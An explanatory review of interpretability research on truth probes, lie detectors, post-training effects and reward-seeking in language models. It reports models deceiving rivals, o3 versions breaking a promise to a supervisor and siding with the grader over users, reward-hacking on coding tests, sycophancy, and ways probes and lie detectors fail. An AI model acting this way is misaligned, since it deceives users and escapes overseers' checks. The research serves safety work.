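A truth probe fitted to people's labels can inherit their mistakes, and people can't label statements they can't check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on a logical property of truth, which is that "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question.

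The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last. Finally, they train a probe that turns the activations into two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p⁺, is the probability that "Yes" is the true answer, and the second, p⁻, is the probability that "No" is. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

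L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it rewards consistency. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5 to both answers, so the second term penalises this. If the question is "Are cats mammals?" and the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both. To get a single answer, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and count anything above 0.5 as a yes.

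The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because reversing all of a consistent probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues compared both versions with the correct answers and kept the more accurate one.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten collections of questions. Some of the collections asked for judgements rather than facts, such as whether a film review was positive. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for the models' tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between wordings of the prompt as the accuracy of the models' own answers.

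The most encouraging test used a misleading prompt that began with several wrongly answered questions. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS could withstand such a prompt came mainly from UnifiedQA.

### Zero loss without truth

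A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is far from the only property that satisfies the loss. Their first theorem covers any yes-or-no property of the questions. Take the property "the question mentions an animal" and the question "Are cats reptiles?" The question does mention an animal, so a probe that follows this property gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Its loss is

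[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

A probe that follows the truth gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, and its loss is

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

"Is Paris in France?" mentions no animal, so the animal probe gives 0 and 1, and its loss is again zero. The probe therefore has zero loss on every question, even though it labels all questions about animals "yes" and all others "no".

The theorem undermines the argument that a low loss is a sign of truth, but it doesn't show that training will find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to express a given property, and its outputs can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. The property a probe follows depends partly on what stands out in the activations, which a prompt can change.

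### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling it positive or negative, so the true version was the one that matched the review. With these prompts, CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. The accuracy of all three methods on sentiment fell to about 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes now separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts perfectly.

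Real prompts rarely end in "Banana", so the next experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods again failed to predict the review's sentiment but accurately predicted Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that methods like CCS will confuse what a model knows with what a simulated character believes. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. But the Alice experiment doesn't prove that the probes found a belief. As the researchers point out, the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched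 the one at the end of the prompt. Since everyone in the prompt copies Alice, an ending that agrees with her is also the most predictable one.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was always correct except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so the probes had no stated answer to match. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

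Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but CCS had failed to find it.

### Which context should count?

Training a probe with labels doesn't remove the prompt's influence altogether, and some of that influence is legitimate. Nobody can judge "The children are wet" without knowing which children, but it is true of a picture that shows four children playing in water. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of sentences like these to test CCS and several probes trained with labels. The probes generally responded to relevant sentences, as they should, but they also responded to irrelevant ones.

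Even a neutral question can change what a probe finds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", first on their own and then after the question "Is the following correct?", with the same labels both times. For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the two probes' truth directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Directions fitted with differently worded questions agreed closely, so whether the prompt asks for a judgment at all seems to matter most.

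### Opposite day

A longer prompt can even reverse a direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a direction for "factuality" through conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, with "yes" right as often as "no". They put each question into the prompt with each possible answer, as if Gemma had given it, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted a probe to 90% of the questions and kept the rest for testing.

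To measure how well the probe separated correct from incorrect answers, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for the answer a to the question q, a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ is the incorrect one. If the probe gives 3 to the correct answer and −2 to the incorrect one, the question adds 5 to the margin, and if the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin therefore means that the probe scores incorrect answers higher than correct ones on average.

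The researchers then put a short exchange before the test questions. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gives two false answers, including that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the false answers. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

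Gemma's knowledge of astronomy probably had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction may have tracked which answer was appropriate to give. Post-training encourages true answers, so in an ordinary prompt the appropriate answer is also the true one, and they could not distinguish the two with the data they used to fit the probe. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, as did both directions in Qwen3 14B, another company's model.

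### A stricter direction that also reversed

Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction to general facts in ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling the true answers as true in both. A direction that fits all these examples must track something that stays the same when the model is told to answer falsely.

They tested it on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had taken part in neither, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

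For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
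| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness result is the weaker of the two because people disagree about whether a model could have experiences. A negative margin on the consciousness questions shows only that Gemma moved away from the answer the researchers counted as factual. The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

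The researchers found a similar reversal when they repeated only the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the effect didn't depend on the borrowed scripts. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. CCS was less robust than the probes trained with labels. Even CCS probes that had classified at least 90% of general facts correctly often fell below chance on such facts after a conversation.

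Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. In one test, the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, and the margin barely changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma shifted it somewhat more. Unusual claims in the prompt are evidently not enough to reverse the direction.

### Persuasion, role-play or a mislabelled probe

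The conversation may have changed what Gemma treats as true. Its concept of truth can't have reversed entirely, since the results for general facts did not reverse. But if the conversation led Gemma to treat false claims about chakras as true, even a perfect truth probe would reverse on those claims, and the negative margin would accurately reflect Gemma's mistake.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on role-play, in which the activations represent what Gemma's current character would assert. When they replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. A lasting change of view would probably not reverse with every turn. They also added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers, and this moved the margin back considerably, but not enough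 to make it positive. The weak effect of stories is also consistent with role-play, since an author doesn't have to believe the story.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces the idea behind this explanation to earlier proposals that language models infer what sort of person probably produced a text, including whether that person is truthful.

The direction may also have been measuring how likely an answer was, or how well it complied with the prompt, all along, rather than truth. Both usually coincide with truth. This is compatible with role-play, because a direction that tracks what the current character would assert also tracks truth as long as the character is an honest assistant. The key question is whether Gemma also has a representation of truth that stays the same when its role changes.

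A researcher could look for a separate representation of truth by fitting a probe to examples where truth conflicts with likelihood, compliance and the role's opinions. If that probe still worked in new conversations, the direction that reversed had measured something other than truth. If Gemma had instead been persuaded, it should defend the claim when challenged and rely on it in other answers, even after it leaves the role.

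### Separating truth from compliance

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe meant to track truth can track a different property instead. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those cases could be measuring either. If it tracks the prescribed answer, it will get the true bit backwards with a rival, because the two are then always opposites.

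Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. In a version of Gemma 2 that had learned to deceive rivals every time, a probe fitted to ally cases scored 0.006 on rival cases. A probe fitted to both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

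The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only have read a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from. Fitting a probe to mixed cases doesn't always solve the problem, since Lampinen and colleagues' stricter direction also came from mixed cases and still reversed. Unless the conversations actually changed what Gemma represents as true, opposite day had separated truth from one property that can be confused with it, but not from all of them.

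von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes for truth and deception on more realistic role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed both the character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by the prompt. One of the probes reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. On Llama, this probe scored 0.901 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.328 when both followed the character prompt.

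To find out why such probes failed, the researchers designed tests in which truth conflicted with other properties. In one test, the prompt asks the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probe has to choose between a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, apparently because they had learned to detect compliance with instructions. The exception got some of the other tests backwards.

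The researchers trained a new probe on simple facts, negated facts, and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. With the shared character prompt, it scored 0.976 on Llama, and it never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models. So a direction can still separate true answers from false ones during role-play, even in Gemma 3 27B, whose direction reversed in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. This is evidence against persuasion, at least when a prompt simply assigns the character.

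The study's labels also fail to separate a human concept, truth, from a machine concept, what the model's default assistant normally says. The researchers defined a lie as an answer that contradicts what the assistant consistently says, and they dropped every question the assistant got wrong. The two concepts therefore gave the same labels, and the new probe could be detecting either one. They differ when the assistant is mistaken, which is where people would most like a truth probe to work.

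### Does the model stand by its role?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They gave 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and looked at false claims that each persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model on a persona's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. Prompting alone also left the model's representation of truth largely intact.

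The researchers then had a model assert one of the claims and told it that many experts disagree. The models trained on a persona stood by the claim 14.2% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. When a later question depended on the claim, these models reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

Other kinds of training had deeper effects. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the truth score of false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them by 0.28. The misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Because the same tests can detect this deeper change, the small effect of the personas is more convincing.

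von Klinski and colleagues object that Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, which the model might never have made itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that a scoring method that puts the statements in the model's own turn gave much the same results.

It is still unclear why the personas barely moved the probes in Llama while the conversations reversed the direction in Gemma. The two studies used different models, and one scored whole statements while the other scored a "Yes" or "No". A long conversation may also establish a role more firmly than a description does. *Not One Belief* (2026) also cites a dialogue experiment with two cooperating language models, in which one model's assertion shifted the other's representation of whether a claim was true.

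The most direct test would be to replay the chakra conversation to Gemma 3 27B and apply von Klinski and colleagues' probe to its answers. They leave long conversations to future work, and no one seems to have published this test. If the probe still scored true claims about chakras above false ones, Gemma would still be representing the truth while asserting the opposite. If the scores reversed, Gemma might have changed its view, or the probe might have another flaw. Challenging Gemma's claims outside the role would help to show which.

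### A direction that the model may not use

With enough labelled examples, researchers can often find a direction that works across very different prompts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the probes mostly failed when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest or when it changed its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all of these cases did well on all of them.

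But the model may not rely on such a direction when it answers. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made it favour correct answers more, while pushing them along the general direction made it do slightly worse. Jayabahu tried something similar on the version of Gemma 2 that always deceived rivals, using the direction that had scored 1.000, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

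The effect of a push can also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations, just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes it more likely to answer yes. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no.

A direction fitted to people's labels in every available context follows the human concept of truth because the researchers selected it to do so. A developer building an alarm for false statements would want this direction, whether or not the model uses it. The direction that reversed is better for predicting what Gemma will claim about chakras, because Gemma's answers reversed with it.

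## Authorship, truth and the grader's wishes: what post-training changes

A model's activations can contain the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. So when post-training changes a model's answers, it may have changed what information the model represents, or only how the model uses that information to answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to distinguish these two possibilities, using "representation" for the information a probe can read from the activations and "readout" for the way the model turns that information into an answer.

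### Asking a model who wrote a text

Laubrock had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. This is a convenient test because the correct answer is on record and the whole text is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from a local newspaper and 238 textbook summaries. In each collection, people wrote some of the texts and language models wrote the rest on the same topics.

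Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged the texts, and so did their post-trained versions. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and Laubrock recorded how strongly the model preferred one word to the other:

preference for "AI" = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

To score these preferences, Laubrock used a measure from psychology called sensitivity, or d′. Suppose a judge says "AI" for 69% of the AI texts (hits) and for 31% of the human texts (false alarms). Then

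d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.31) ≈ 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. If the judge has 31% hits and 69% false alarms instead, d′ is about −1.0. Such a judge can tell the texts apart but swaps the labels. A judge who says "AI" for 90% of both kinds of text has a d′ of 0, so a bias towards one answer can't by itself produce a negative d′.

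In most cases, the models gave nearly every text the same answer, so Laubrock calculated d′ from the ranking of the preferences. The formula is d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), with the AI texts as the positive examples. Jayabahu also used AUROC to score probes. A d′ of 1.0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

### What the probes found and what the models answered

Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers did much worse. The table gives the d′ of each base model's answers, followed by that of its post-trained version with the same prompt:

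| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

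Many of these values are below zero, so the models often preferred "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons and by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56).

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Laubrock repeated the test with a paraphrased question and with the question placed before the text. The average fall across all three prompts was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three. The decline is therefore a tendency across these models, and a developer couldn't assume it would occur in any particular one.

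The models' activations contain many features of a text's wording, and which of these point to an AI depends on the kind of text. The models don't seem to have one general concept of AI authorship that fails to show up in their answers. A simple classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. Both had also learned from labelled texts of the same kind, while the models had seen no labels. When Laubrock fitted probes to the newspaper passages and applied them to the chats, the probes tended to get the authorship backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models.

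The models were partly wrong about which features to look for. On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the students'. Laubrock suggests the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype, since older assistants wrote formally, but the study doesn't test this.

Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt improved most models' answers, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. If post-training had only given the models a wrong belief about AI writing, the examples might have closed this gap.

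Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. In another test, the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal judge who takes the stated share at face value, the log-odds of "AI" should rise between the two prompts by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved by 6% to 51% of this amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved by more than the full amount, and the most responsive moved by almost four times the amount. Post-trained models gave more extreme preferences in general, which explains part of the difference. Still, one sentence about the collection could move their preferences a long way, even though it contained no information about the text itself.

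### Exchanging parts of two models

OLMo 2 and Apertus show when the change happened, because their developers published a version from after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, d′ fell during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. It fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. The later stages changed it little.

Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, to find where in the network the change occurred. In Apertus, the first 8 of the 32 layers affected the result more than the rest, which would not be the case if fine-tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer. d′ was 0.59 when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, and −0.50 when the two models were swapped.

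Both values lie outside the range of the two original models, so stitching has effects of its own. Laubrock points out that stitching can show which weights account for the difference, but not where the model computes it.

A second method, activation patching, leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher runs both versions on the same prompt and copies the activations at chosen words from one version into the other. At layer 16, copying the activations for the text itself changed almost nothing. Copying those for the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference. For example, the fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when it was given the base model's activations at these later positions.

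This supports the idea that fine-tuning changed the readout, but only from about the middle of the network onwards. In the lower layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

### Negated statements

Nobody outside the project can rerun the authorship tests, because the texts are private, confidential or under copyright. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses with publicly available statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

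This time, post-training improved the answers of four of the six models. Probes could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in all six base models, but OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, and Apertus's had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's d′ to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54, which is the highest value possible with this many statements. Both Gemma models also improved. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models had already ranked the statements perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

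Laubrock fitted another probe to simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the two weaker base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, it classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true, so it was probably detecting whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe classified the negated statements correctly.

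This qualifies the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that a truth direction survives post-training. Their main tests of whether a truth probe transfers between model versions did not include the negated city statements. Two properties can look like one stable concept of truth until a test separates them, as opposite day did for truth and compliance.

It also makes the split between representation and readout less clear. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12. This alone transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use a better representation when they received one. In Apertus, the same procedure transferred at most 23%. Fine-tuning improved the same judgment in both models, but largely by changing the representation in OLMo 2 and the readout in Apertus.

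The training data may explain why truth judgments improved and authorship judgments got worse. Laubrock searched the dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A search of a sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. This is only a correlation, and other material, such as mathematics problems, could also have taught the models to read "not" correctly.

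### Two thousand labelled judgments

Laubrock tested the effect of training data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model in five ways. Every version trained on the same 20,000 conversations from the original fine-tuning data. Four of them also received about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The labels for authorship were correct in one version, random in another, and in a third followed the stereotype that formal texts come from an AI. The fourth practised an unrelated judgment about the topic of the text. The table gives the d′ of their answers about authorship:

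| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper | Textbook | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality stereotype | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news, the newspaper passages and the textbook summaries, but reversed them on the chats. Probes still separated the chats about as well as in the base model, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42.

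This probably happened because the model had learned what distinguishes AI news from human news and then applied it to chats, where the same features indicate the opposite. To check this, Laubrock scored each chat message with a probe fitted to news in the base model. The scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Two classifiers that used only word or letter patterns from the news predicted the answers less well, so the model seems to have used features that its base version already represented.

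The developer's labels in this experiment were all correct for the human concept, "an AI wrote this text". But they also fitted a narrower rule, "this text resembles AI news", and the training texts contained no evidence for one over the other.

The experiment shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of a model's answers. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official post-training, because the version trained only on the 20,000 conversations did not reproduce it. The official training used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the model's weights, while Laubrock's version trained only a small set of added weights.

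The study is also limited because it has a single author and covers only small open models. In a pilot test with the chats, the larger commercial models rarely answered "AI", even for messages they had written themselves. But their confidence ratings mostly ranked the messages in the right order, so the backwards rankings may be less common in stronger models.

### How a good reward can teach something else

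Rewards leave the same kind of gap as labels. Suppose a developer rewards only correct answers. Half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers are long, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. So 60% of all its answers are long. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and nothing else changes, the share of long answers becomes

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

The model now writes longer answers, although the developer never rewarded length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulated system. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a second trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when it was negatively correlated. A trait that no action displayed could not rise, even if it would have been positively correlated with the reward.

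Training can also teach a model to pay attention to the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This side effect is more serious than a preference for length, which is fairly harmless. Developers design a grader to reward what they or their users want, and as long as it does, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to satisfy people. The two can behave differently when, for example, the grader is a reward model with flawed preferences.

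### Who does o3 try to please?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference between the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, that presented a preference of the grader's as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test.

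They made two copies of each model. One learned, for example, that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the compact form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers mostly reported this gap in log-odds:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.2

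The opposing preferences are important because, when the documents in early trials described only one party's wishes, the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding tests. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

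They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control. Their preferences among these other three changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to whoever the documents described. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

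Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. These were the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

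Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. It may already have assumed this, since coding rewards usually measure whether tasks get finished. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general. But that wouldn't explain why the gap between the two sets was so much larger in the late version.

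The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Newer models show related signs, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing the activations against a direction for the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training.

Højmark and colleagues argue that a model might learn to follow the grader, rather than learn what people want in each task, because following the grader works in almost any training environment. A blog post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant, even if it is rare at the start. Flawed tests make the problem worse. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding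 tests followed the grader's style preference by an average margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

For such a model, "good" means something close to "what the grader would reward". People shaped this machine concept at every step without intending the result. It is hard to correct with more training of the same kind, because a model that predicts the grader well gets the same reward as one that does what the developer wants. An improvement evaluation can fail for the same reason if the model recognises that it is being graded, so the evaluation has to include cases where the grader's wishes differ from people's wishes.

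### Is post-training superficial?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. If the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave most of a model's concepts unchanged.

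Critics replied that models often keep improving with far more examples than that. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using "knowledge" and "superficial" in different senses. They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

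The program can contain a prompt, training examples or additional weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. With a program of about 545 bytes, shorter than a typical paragraph, they raised the accuracy of a pretrained 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on school mathematics to 72.2%. Without such a program, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

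Post-training greatly reduced the size of the program needed for good performance. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 needed a program of around 600 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs larger than about one kilobyte. The post-training data included examples from the mathematics test, which may explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach with a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it can do more than make existing abilities easier to use.

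Comparisons of activations also give mixed results. Du and colleagues located where Llama stores facts by copying activations from true statements into false ones and checking whether the model's verdict changed. The locations were almost the same before and after post-training. Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

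Post-training also changes behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well models predict people's responses in behavioural experiments, and the base model did better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, but it grew over successive generations of Qwen models. Some of the change may be more than stylistic, since *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that post-training alters how models process repeated information.

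The evidence on authorship partly supports the hypothesis. Probes fitted to the text in a base model worked almost as well on the post-trained version, at least where the task was hard enough for a drop to show. But the change from post-training involved early layers and made the model's judgments worse, so it was more than a change of format.

A user's opinion can also keep a model from using what it knows. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied factual questions that a post-trained Llama model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. The user's opinion affected the activations at the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved its answer, and steered retrieval towards the wrong option. Switching off a small set of components that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and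 hardly changed accuracy on the same questions when the user gave no opinion.

The amount of information post-training adds is a poor guide to how much it matters. A program that swaps the words "human" and "AI" in a model's answers would take only a few bytes, but would turn a d′ of −1 into a d′ of 1. "Do what the grader rewards" is also a short rule, and a model could adopt it without losing any of its knowledge about code, honesty or what its developers want.

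## Sparse autoencoders: a tool that fails one evaluation and passes another

Laubrock's probes, like the probes for truth, tested for a concept that the researcher had chosen and labelled in advance. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers instead first split a model's activations into thousands of features, and then try to find out what each one means. In 2025, two large studies found that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods. Other researchers continued to make discoveries with them, but the two groups were mostly testing different things.

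### How a feature gets its name

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is much larger than the input, but only a few of its units, called features, are active at once. In an example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model represents each piece of a word as 768 numbers. The autoencoder re-expresses these as 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active.

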